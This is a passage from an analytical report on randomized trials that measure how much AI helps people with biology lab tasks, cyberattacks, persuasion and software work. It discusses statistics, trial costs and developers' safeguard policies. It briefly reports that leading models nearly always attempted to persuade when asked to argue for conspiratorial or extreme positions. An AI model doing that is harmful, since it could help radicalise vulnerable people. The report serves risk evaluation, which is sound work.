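| Akbulut and colleagues, investment | 10,101 people across nine studies | One-sided cards | Told to manipulate | Bonus invested | Odds ratio 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |

Nobody can rank these estimates by danger, because they use different scales and comparisons. Organisations also use "uplift" to mean different things, so "no significant uplift" may refer to different quantities in different documents. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, RAND researchers have used the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Security Institute has tied it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it for CBRN weapons without defining how to measure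 it. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants.

### What the control arm may use

An internet-only control arm made sense in 2023, when most people still looked things up without AI. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so researchers have to remove AI from the control group's internet access. Active Site and Zhang and colleagues both did this, so their control participants used a version of the internet that few people still use.

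Alternatively, the control arm can use AI that is already available. The trial then measures how much the new model adds to existing ones, rather than how much AI adds in total over the internet. Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as the gain over what an attacker could achieve with other publicly available tools. Free chatbots are such tools, but the control group in their trial had only a search engine, so the uplift attributed to Amazon's model could have included help that people could already get elsewhere.

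Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss a large cumulative gain, which one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose 5 percent of novices can do a task with the internet alone, and each of four successive models adds 3 percentage points. Most trials could not detect a gain that small, yet by the fourth model the success rate has more than tripled, to 17 percent. A trial with three arms (internet only, an existing model and the new one) would measure the new model's gain over both the internet alone and the existing model, but would need 50 percent more participants.

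Control participants may also use AI in secret. The practitioners suggested giving them restricted laptops, keeping the arms in separate places, and offering an "amnesty" after the study, when people can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. They also said that paying people for success gives them some of a real attacker's motivation but gives the control arm a reason to cheat.

### People who won't work without AI

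A newer problem is that some people refuse to give up AI. METR (2026) encountered this while measuring whether AI tools speed up experienced software developers. In its first study, in early 2025, developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent longer). The second study began that August and covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The ten developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more).

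METR considers the new figures unreliable. A growing number of developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks that prohibited it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

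Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that developers never submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10 percent of the time on six of them and 60 percent on the other four. The average saving across all ten is 30 percent. If she withholds the four tasks where AI helps most, a randomized study of the other six will find a saving of only 10 percent.

In weapons trials the researchers choose the tasks, so participants cannot hold back the ones where AI would help most, but people can still decline to take part. Active Site accepted only people willing to be placed in either arm, and dropout was almost equal in the two, so there is no sign that refusals distorted its 2025 comparison. But nobody knows who stayed away, and if the people least willing to spend eight weeks without AI are the ones who benefit most from it, the trial may have understated uplift.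 A trial could also overstate uplift if people in the control arm have always studied with chatbots and are poor at finding information without them, because an attacker used to working without chatbots would gain less from the model.

### Who takes part, and what they get

"Novice" describes quite different people in different trials. An English graduate who had never studied biology would have been ineligible for Amazon's biology scenario, which required a relevant course, but eligible for Active Site's trial. The same graduate would have been typical of the people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues. Some of Zhang's participants, though novices in biology, had experience testing language models and writing prompts.

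Cost often determines who takes part. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a study of AI in legal work used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Such substitutions matter less in persuasion experiments, where paid online participants at least belong to the public that a campaign wants to reach. Average effects are also more informative for persuasion, because a campaign gains from shifting many people's views slightly, whereas a biological attack might need only one unusually able person. A weapons trial could find no average uplift even if the model greatly helped the best 2 percent of participants and distracted some of the others.

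In the Active Site trial, participants' total use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. The trial therefore estimated the effect of offering people models, and participants who barely used them diluted the measured effect. This is the right estimate for predicting what would happen if a typical novice got access. For a study of the most a model could do, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends training participants in AI, making the interface easy to use, and possibly removing safeguards. It suggests training both arms, as Active Site did, so that the training cannot explain a difference between them.

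A few hours of training can't reproduce years of practice. One practitioner expected a person who had never used generative AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Another complained that people confuse how well users can exploit a model today with how well they could exploit it a few years after its release. Trials measure the first, but a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know the second, because it can't take the weights back.

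The treatment can also change during the trial. Paskov and colleagues identified nine difficulties and judged only this one to be specific to language models. A researcher preparing a cyberattack study noticed that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches the whole treatment arm at once, the comparison with the control arm stays fair, but the result describes a mixture of models. Adding a model to the ones participants can choose from may make little difference. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through Zhang's study, and only 11 percent of participants used it. Developers could prevent mid-study changes by guaranteeing access to a fixed version until the study ends.

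### Answers, finished work and actions

In biology, the measured effect depends heavily on the outcome. Zhang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.16 for answering questions, while Active Site's result for completing the laboratory tasks converts to an odds ratio of about 0.78, with a rough interval from 0.2 to 3.0. The two studies' intervals overlap slightly, but a direct comparison of the odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.02, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, but they differed in their participants, safeguards and time limits as well as their outcomes, so the manual skill needed for the laboratory tasks may account for only part of the gap.

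Persuasion research has found no such consistent drop between what people say and what they do. Akbulut and colleagues usually found smaller effects on behaviour than on belief, but the petition experiments raised the rate of real signatures by 13 to 20 percentage points. Unlike growing cells, which a person may fail at for two months, signing a petition takes a minute and needs no skill, so nearly everyone who decides to do it will succeed.

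### Why persuasion trials can detect one or two points

Suppose researchers want to know whether one instruction makes a chatbot 1 point more persuasive than another on a scale from 0 to 100. With 80 percent power, the usual 0.05 level and the adjusted standard deviation of about 15 points from the UK experiments, the formula for averages gives

n per arm = 2 × 15² × (1.96 + 0.842)² / 1² ≈ 3,530

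or about 7,060 conversations. Chen and colleagues paid $2.39 per conversation to recruit people through Prolific. At that price, the participants would cost about $17,000.

Now suppose researchers want to detect a rise of 1 percentage point in the share of novices who complete Active Site's core tasks, from 6.6 to 7.6 percent:

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [0.066 × 0.934 + 0.076 × 0.924] / 0.01² ≈ 10,350

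The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants. At that rate, a trial of 20,700 people would cost $257 million. The actual cost would be lower because many of the costs are fixed, but no sponsor is likely to pay anything close to it.

The laboratory trial needs about three times as many participants as the persuasion trial, and each costs roughly 5,000 times as much. Persuasion researchers can buy thousands of ten-minute sessions for less than the cost of two laboratory participants, so most of the difference in precision comes from price.

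The type of outcome also affects how many participants a trial needs. An opinion scale measures how far each person moved, whereas a count of people who finish a task is prone to floor effects. Suppose laboratory skill follows a normal distribution, the top 6.6 percent of people finish, and a model raises everyone's skill by 0.3 standard deviations. The share who finish rises to 11.4 percent. Detecting the improvement takes about 550 people per arm if researchers record only who finished, but about 175 if they measure everyone's skill directly.

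### Getting more from a small trial

Counting completed steps is a rough measure of that underlying skill, and it works best if the steps are spread across the whole task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* acknowledges that its pre-registered milestones came rather late, so a person who had made a good start could look the same as one who had made none. The researchers divided the tasks into finer steps afterwards, which was more informative but gave them more freedom in choosing what to count. With any such measure, partial progress may not matter, because someone who completes nine of the ten steps for making a virus still has no virus.

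Testing each person both with and without a model can reduce the number of participants needed much further. If a person's two scores correlate at ρ, the study needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a trial with two separate arms. With a correlation of 0.6, that is a fifth as many, or 70 people in total instead of 350 for the skill measure in the example. This design suits short, separate questions like those in Zhang's study, but not laboratory work, because someone who has learned to grow cells with a model's help can't unlearn it before trying again without one. METR's developer study also compared people with themselves, which let the developers withhold tasks. METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but expects this to reduce statistical power and make even more people refuse.

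Pooling combines results from several tasks or trials. Five trials of Active Site's size would include 765 people, just over the roughly 700 needed to detect a doubling of the success rate. At two trials a year, they would take more than two years, and the pooled estimate would average over models of very different ability. Pooling across tasks, as Active Site did, avoids the wait but assumes that the tasks are alike.

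A better pilot might have corrected Active Site's overestimate of how many novices would succeed, but a small one might not have been enough. If one person in a group of 20 succeeds, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1 to 25 percent, which includes both the control arm's actual 6.6 percent and the 18.8 percent the researchers had expected. Seven successes among 100 people would narrow the interval to between 3 and 14 percent. A pilot that large is nearly a trial in itself, but anyone who repeats the tasks can now use the success rate from Active Site's control arm. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents as cheap pilot participants. This could help researchers find badly designed computer tasks, but it wouldn't show them how often a beginner will contaminate a dish of cells.

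A set of well-spaced steps, specified in advance, looks like the best of these remedies for laboratory trials. It needs no extra participants, and researchers can still report how many people finished.

### A year's work for eight weeks of data

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, writes in an essay for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. The cost works out at about $84 for every hour participants spent in the laboratory. For comparison, he estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench $2.9 million.

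Developers can rerun benchmarks on each new model for very little money, but Righetti argues that this overstates their value relative to trials, because much of a benchmark's value for safety lay in showing that models were still worse than experts. Once models beat the experts, often within months, the benchmark can no longer rule out danger, and somebody has to pay for a harder test. He thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them, especially people good at operations, and that money matters less.

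Time is a harder constraint than money. Four frontier models launched while the Active Site trial was running, and companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. RAND's cyberattack trial ended in January 2026, and its report appeared on May 28. Sperisen and colleagues later showed that, by then, publicly available agents could already solve the challenges that nearly all the participants had failed.

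Righetti therefore proposes running in-depth trials outside the release cycle, perhaps twice a year, with several models in each. Developers would keep using benchmarks for individual releases, and the trials would show whether the benchmarks were still a good guide to what people can do. AI companies could pool the funding, or government institutes could run the trials. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting and watch how results changed as new models came out. He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good filters take months to develop.

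The proposal depends on the developer being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds a problem with a model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. Nobody can tighten the safeguards on a model whose weights are already on thousands of other machines. Righetti acknowledges this, and also that the plan fails if the risk between trials is too great.

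Righetti argues that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once participants have been recruited. That is true if they choose freely from a menu of models, but the trial then gives only one estimate for the whole menu. Separate estimates for three models would need three treatment arms, each as large as the single one in the original trial. Two trials a year would also produce only six results in three years to check the benchmarks against. Still, at $3.8 million a year, the plan is cheap for companies of this size, and six results would be far better than one. Righetti is not neutral, since he helped run the trial and his essay encourages people to apply for jobs at Active Site.

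### Who pays, and who supplies the model

A developer can test a model before anyone else has it, but a finding of dangerous uplift can delay the release or make it more expensive. The developer also chooses the task, the threshold and how much to publish. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that readers of developers' reports often cannot tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan.

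Governments have no product to sell, and the UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to study a kind of attacker that a company might prefer to ignore. But governments have reasons for secrecy. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people who ran them. Those researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, because of security or commercial concerns.

Independent groups still depend on developers. Active Site took industry money through the Frontier Model Forum, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with the trial's design or operations. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* discloses that OpenAI supplied the model and technical assistance for the pilot at Los Alamos. Such cooperation is hard to avoid when a trial needs a closed model without its usual filters. Funders that work to prevent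 pandemics, such as Sentinel Bio, may have a reason to hope for an alarming result.

Active Site's procedures protect against sponsor influence better than its funding does. An independent statistician assigned participants using a public source of random numbers, and a separate committee decided who had met the attendance standard without knowing which arm each participant was in. A sponsor would have found it difficult to bias the result at either stage. Contracts can also guarantee researchers the right to publish, although a small group that needs a company's model may lack the bargaining power to insist on it.

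In autumn 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research with AI and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports that it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google DeepMind will work with it on research. Up to two-thirds of the lab's resources could therefore come from two companies whose models it has reason to investigate. The public share alone would pay for dozens of trials at Active Site's price, so the government could fund such work without the companies' money, though it would still need their models.

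### Interviews, guidelines and the 0.005 level

The field is small enough that some people both run trials and study how they are run. Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 experts in the summer of 2025 and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked for an AI company. Two members of their team also worked on the Active Site trial. Their findings are a good record of what practitioners worry about, but they come from people who run these studies and show little about whether outsiders find the results useful.

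The practitioners wanted shared libraries of tasks, so each team would not have to invent its own, and standard control conditions for common settings. They also suggested advisory boards to decide which details are too dangerous to publish, with fuller reports for authorized readers. One pointed out that companies often release products to some users before others, which creates a comparison group at almost no cost. This could work well for studying opinions or productivity, but it is less promising for weapons because researchers cannot observe what the few malicious users do.

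*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* addresses similar concerns with 33 recommendations. For example, it recommends giving both arms the same interface, with the AI features disabled for the control arm, so that the effect of a better screen layout isn't mistaken for the effect of the model. It also recommends that researchers declare free access to a company's models as a form of support and state in advance how large an effect would matter in practice. A group of researchers proposed the recommendations, using Claude to suggest some of the candidates and then revising them. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves a study.

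The most debatable recommendation is the significance level of 0.005 for new claims, which comes from a 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues. The guidelines justify it because early studies set precedents, but it requires large samples. Detecting the effects they advise planning for, 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, takes roughly 170 to 300 people per arm at this level and 80 percent power. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 people. With two arms and the same significance level and power, a study of that size could detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

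The guidelines allow a less strict significance level for direct replications and for pre-registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. Many persuasion experiments are large enough to qualify, but every weapons trial is far too small. The rule would therefore be strictest for the small trials that already miss most real effects. A better rule for those trials would set the level by weighing the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed danger. The guidelines also advise treating p-values as a matter of degree and always reporting the size of an effect with its interval, which would help readers whichever level researchers choose.

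## What null and modest results imply for judgments of danger

A trial that finds no significant difference has failed to show that a model helps. Many researchers never decide how large a gain would matter, which they would also need to do to show that any help the model gives is too small to worry about.

### Ruling out a gain of a given size

In an equivalence test, researchers start by assuming that the model's effect is at least as large as a chosen margin, whereas in an ordinary test they start by assuming that it has no effect. They can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin only if the data contradict their starting assumption. Drug researchers usually check both directions, because a copy of a drug can be too strong or too weak. For dangerous uplift only a gain matters, so researchers need to check only whether the upper end of the confidence interval lies below the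 margin. For a test at the 0.05 level, they use a 90 percent interval.

Here are four invented trials, with a margin of 5 percentage points:

| Measured gain in points (90% interval) | Significant gain? | Gain of 5 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (−11 to +13) | No | No |
| 0 (−2 to +2) | No | Yes |
| +3 (+1.5 to +4.5) | Yes | Yes |
| +9 (+4 to +14) | Yes | No |

Of the two trials that a summary of the field would list as null results, only the one that measured 0 is a reason to worry less, because its interval is narrow. The one that measured +1 has an interval wide enough to include a large uplift. The trial that measured +3 found real uplift, but it is more reassuring than the +1 trial because its interval rules out an effect that large.

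A rough calculation from the published counts of the Active Site laboratory trial puts the upper end of the 90 percent interval at about 5 percentage points for the gain in the share of novices completing the core tasks, and at about 2.2 for the risk ratio. The trial therefore ruled out a 10-point gain but not a doubling. The result counts as equivalence if the margin is 10 points, but it is inconclusive if the margin is twice the control rate. Researchers should therefore fix both the margin and its units before they see the data.

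Ruling out small gains takes a lot of people. Suppose the models make no difference and 6.6 percent of novices succeed in either arm. For an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 5-point gain, a trial needs

n per arm = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.066 × 0.934 / 0.05² ≈ 305

Ruling out a 1-point gain takes about 7,600 participants per arm. If the model really adds 2 points, showing that it adds fewer than 5 takes about 960 per arm, because those values are only 3 points apart.

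### Small changes in a rare event

The size of gain that matters depends on how much harm an attacker could do with it. Suppose 2,000 people will try to cause mass deaths over the next ten years, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 2,000 × 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 20,000. A model that raised each person's chance to 3 in 100,000 would add 40,000 expected deaths, even though almost every attempt would still fail.

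If an AI model raised the success rate at a dangerous task from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, a trial of 150 people could not detect the change. With 75 people in the treatment arm, the chance that even one would succeed is about 0.2 percent. Detecting the change with 80 percent power would take about 785,000 people per arm. Researchers therefore have to test easier tasks and use the results to infer the risk of the rare event.

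Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an unskilled attacker's odds of building a weapon stay extremely low even if a model helps with some of the steps. Many steps must succeed in sequence, and seven steps with a 50 percent chance each give less than a 1 percent chance overall. Raising one step from 50 to 75 percent increases the total only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent.

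But that is still one and a half times as many successes, and help with every step compounds. If a model multiplied each step's chance by 1.42, Active Site's pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task, the chance of completing every step would rise from 0.8 to about 9 percent. This calculation assumes that models help just as much with steps that need money, equipment or secrecy, and no trial has tested that assumption. If one of those steps is close to impossible for a small group, multiplying the odds of the others by ten still leaves very little risk. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is about these untested steps, so a better estimate of laboratory uplift would not resolve it.

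### Reasons for reassurance

The laboratory result is still the best available evidence on what novices can do, and it was more reassuring than most forecasters had expected. In his essay for METR, Righetti also values the control arm, because experts had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI. The control result is reassuring in itself, since more than nine in ten participants in that arm failed despite having a working laboratory and eight weeks.

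*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* adds that its pooled analysis makes an increase of more than 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely. Even a loose upper limit is progress, because policy debates had relied mostly on theoretical projections. But the limit applies to average uplift, and the researchers caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also showed that benchmark scores can mislead. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anyone relying on that score, or on the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on written questions, would have expected far more laboratory successes than there were.

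The trial's researchers point out that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments generally, so these forecasters' error may partly reflect that tendency rather than a mistaken view of AI.

### Average novices and unusual attackers

An upper limit on average uplift doesn't rule out large uplift for a few exceptional people. Suppose a model makes 2 percent of novices capable of the whole task and does nothing for the rest. An arm of 77 people would contain one or two such novices on average, and there is a 21 percent chance that it would contain none. The trial would almost certainly produce a null result, even though the model would make many novices capable of the task if a large population used it.

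Some critics think that testing novices is a mistake. People with training know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model sooner. By the time beginners succeed in a trial, people with partial training may have been using similar models for months to get past the steps that had stopped them. On this view, a safety threshold based on novices gives warning too late. Some past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people in a chemical attack in Tokyo in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the cult could have killed hundreds had it worked out how to release its weapon effectively. A laboratory trial would not measure whether a model helps with release.

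Experts as a group could be as dangerous as novices, despite the usual reply that there are far more novices. Suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of them with doctorates in biology, and one person in a million in either group would attempt an attack. On average, that gives about 300 novice attackers and 0.2 expert attackers. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. This is quite possible, because a novice's chance of success may be almost zero. For example, experts might succeed once in 100 attempts and novices once in 150,000.

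Transformer also notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Few people have both the skill and the motive. Novices are the right people to study if AI gives skill to people who already have the motive, but not if it mainly helps trained people past one or two obstacles. Both groups need testing, and researchers have done far fewer controlled studies of experts than of novices.

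Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies now, although he expects them to be substantially harder. Experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and dangerous research needs closer oversight. Experts also differ more from each other than novices do, so it would be better to compare each expert's work with and without a model than to compare separate groups.

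### Results that expire, and help that attackers lack

Developers often release better models before a trial's results appear, which weakens evidence against uplift more than evidence for it. If a trial shows that a model gives uplift, later models probably do too, unless their safeguards are stronger. A result that rules out uplift applies only to the models tested and to people with about as much practice as the participants, so it becomes less reassuring as models improve and users gain experience. The control arm's success rate should stay useful for longer, because laboratory skill without AI changes slowly.

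These objections all suggest that trials understate the danger, but trials can also overstate it. Active Site gave participants equipment, materials and weeks of paid time, and many attackers would fail for lack of these with or without AI. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 10 to 20 percent among people with a laboratory, but only one would-be attacker in 100 can get a laboratory. Across all would-be attackers, the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. It still doubles, but the gain is 0.1 percentage points instead of 10.

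Ratios therefore carry over to the real world better than absolute gains do, but they can still be wrong. A trial's ratio is too low if the model also helps people set up a laboratory, and too high if secrecy makes the model's advice harder to follow. Olvera points out that someone working in secret cannot call a repair technician without risking exposure, and has no colleagues to notice when something looks wrong. Righetti concedes that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effect on dangerous biology.

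### Modest persuasion in close contests

Persuasion experiments have measured their effects precisely, but their consequences for elections are uncertain. Suppose a million people vote and one candidate leads by 50.2 to 49.8 percent, or 4,000 votes. The trailing campaign's chatbot talks to 10 percent of voters and wins over a net 3 percent of them, or 3,000 people. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so the total shift is 6,000 votes and the result changes. The same shift would not overturn a lead of 51 to 49 percent, or 20,000 votes. Reaching a tenth of voters would be hard, since few people respond to invitations to chat.

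Repeated conversations could have a larger effect than a single one. In the UK experiments, a conversation moved opinions by about 9 points, and roughly 40 percent of the effect remained a month later. If someone had such a conversation every month, and each added 9 points and 40 percent of the total remained by the next, the effect would eventually reach 15 points after each conversation and fall to 6 before the next. A month after a single conversation, it would be 3.6. The estimates for repeated conversations are probably too high, since people are unlikely to be moved as much by arguments they have already heard. The UK experiments did not test repeated conversations.

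Opposing campaigns can cancel much of each other's effect. If the leading candidate's chatbot reached 8 percent of voters and was equally persuasive, it would win back 2,400 of the 3,000 votes, and the margin would move by only 1,200. This depends on both sides having similar reach, and no campaign has reach similar to that of a popular chatbot's owner.

Averages can hide rare cases in persuasion as well. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that terrorist groups could use models to radicalise vulnerable people. It reports that in August 2025 four leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, nearly always attempted to persuade when asked to argue for controversial or conspiratorial positions. This measures the models' willingness to persuade, not their success. Experiments that try to change ordinary adults'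 views on government policy do not measure success at radicalisation either, because the people most at risk are few and differ from the average volunteer.

### Acting on an uncertain result

A developer can add safeguards only if a trial shows uplift, or add them unless a trial rules uplift out. The hypothetical trial introduced earlier shows how much this choice matters. In that trial, 20 percent of the control arm succeed, and the margin is 10 percentage points.

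| Chance that the developer adds safeguards | Model is useless | Model adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Act when uplift is shown, 100 people per arm | 2.5% | 38% |
| Act unless uplift is ruled out, 100 people per arm | 45% | 95% |
| Act when uplift is shown, 400 people per arm | 2.5% | 91% |
| Act unless uplift is ruled out, 400 people per arm | 3% | 95% |

With 400 people per arm, a rule that waits for proof of danger and a rule that requires proof of safety nearly always lead to the same decision. With 100 per arm, the choice of rule matters more than the data. The first rule would then leave a dangerous model without safeguards most of the time, and the second would restrict a model that provides no uplift almost half the time.

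The better rule depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million, including the legitimate research they block, and would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 percent. Requiring a significant result first would make no sense at those stakes. The costs of safeguards include computing, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

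For weapons and cyberattacks, the largest developers now mostly take precautions unless they can rule the danger out. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that it had. Waiting for confirmation would have delayed the tighter security by several weeks. Google used the same reasoning for Gemini 4 Argon in October. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as stating that it could not rule out that the model was approaching the company's thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological information, and that it had added protections.

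Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also shows that "uplift" can change meaning between a threshold and a release decision. It defines misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, but when Google decides whether to release a model that has reached one, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker protections. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding one of several similar models prevents little harm. But if every developer reasons this way, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

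In the METR essay, Righetti advises building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and he distinguishes building them from switching them on. Active Site's results came out almost eight months after its first session. If filters took another six months to build, a developer that waited for the results before starting would leave a dangerous model unprotected for more than a year. Using filters early also gives developers time to reduce how many harmless scientific questions the filters block. Someone who thinks current models are safe can still accept his argument, because it requires only a fair chance that a later model will be dangerous.

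### Opposite decisions on persuasion

Developers agree much less about persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, made persuasion one of four tracked categories, the dangers the company committed to test for and guard against. OpenAI removed it in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its research categories, which cover possible severe dangers that do not yet qualify for tracking.

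To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion is easier to measure than almost any other danger on OpenAI's list, and the evidence that AI can persuade people is much stronger than the evidence that it helps novices make weapons. The case for including persuasion is weakest on severity and speed, because a changed opinion kills nobody directly and usually fades. But an election result stands even after the opinions that produced it have faded. Usage rules are also a poor substitute for testing, since they apply after release and do not commit the company to measuring how persuasive a new model is.

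Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. A company representative told Axios that the company's new tests included studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Akbulut and colleagues later published nine such studies.

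Google kept the threshold in the April 2026 version of its framework but labels it exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The company recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches the threshold, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be instantaneous or irremediable reflects a similar concern with speed, but Google used speed to choose a level of protection rather than to exclude the risk. Google's approach seems the better response to modest effects, because these experiments cost much less than laboratory trials.

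In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, in the Free Press Journal, reports that much of the framework dates back to 2023. A Help Net Security article that month still listed harmful persuasion among the areas the framework covers, but that describes the original version. The April 2025 version, which OpenAI linked to when it announced its decision on Astra in September, leaves persuasion out.

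Google continues to test for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives manipulation a full assessment alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and the summary Mowshowitz quotes does not list it among the thresholds the model might be approaching. Google's Frontier Safety Framework gives no figure for how large a change in belief or behaviour would reach the manipulation threshold. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework more generally for relying on the company's internal judgment with little external accountability.
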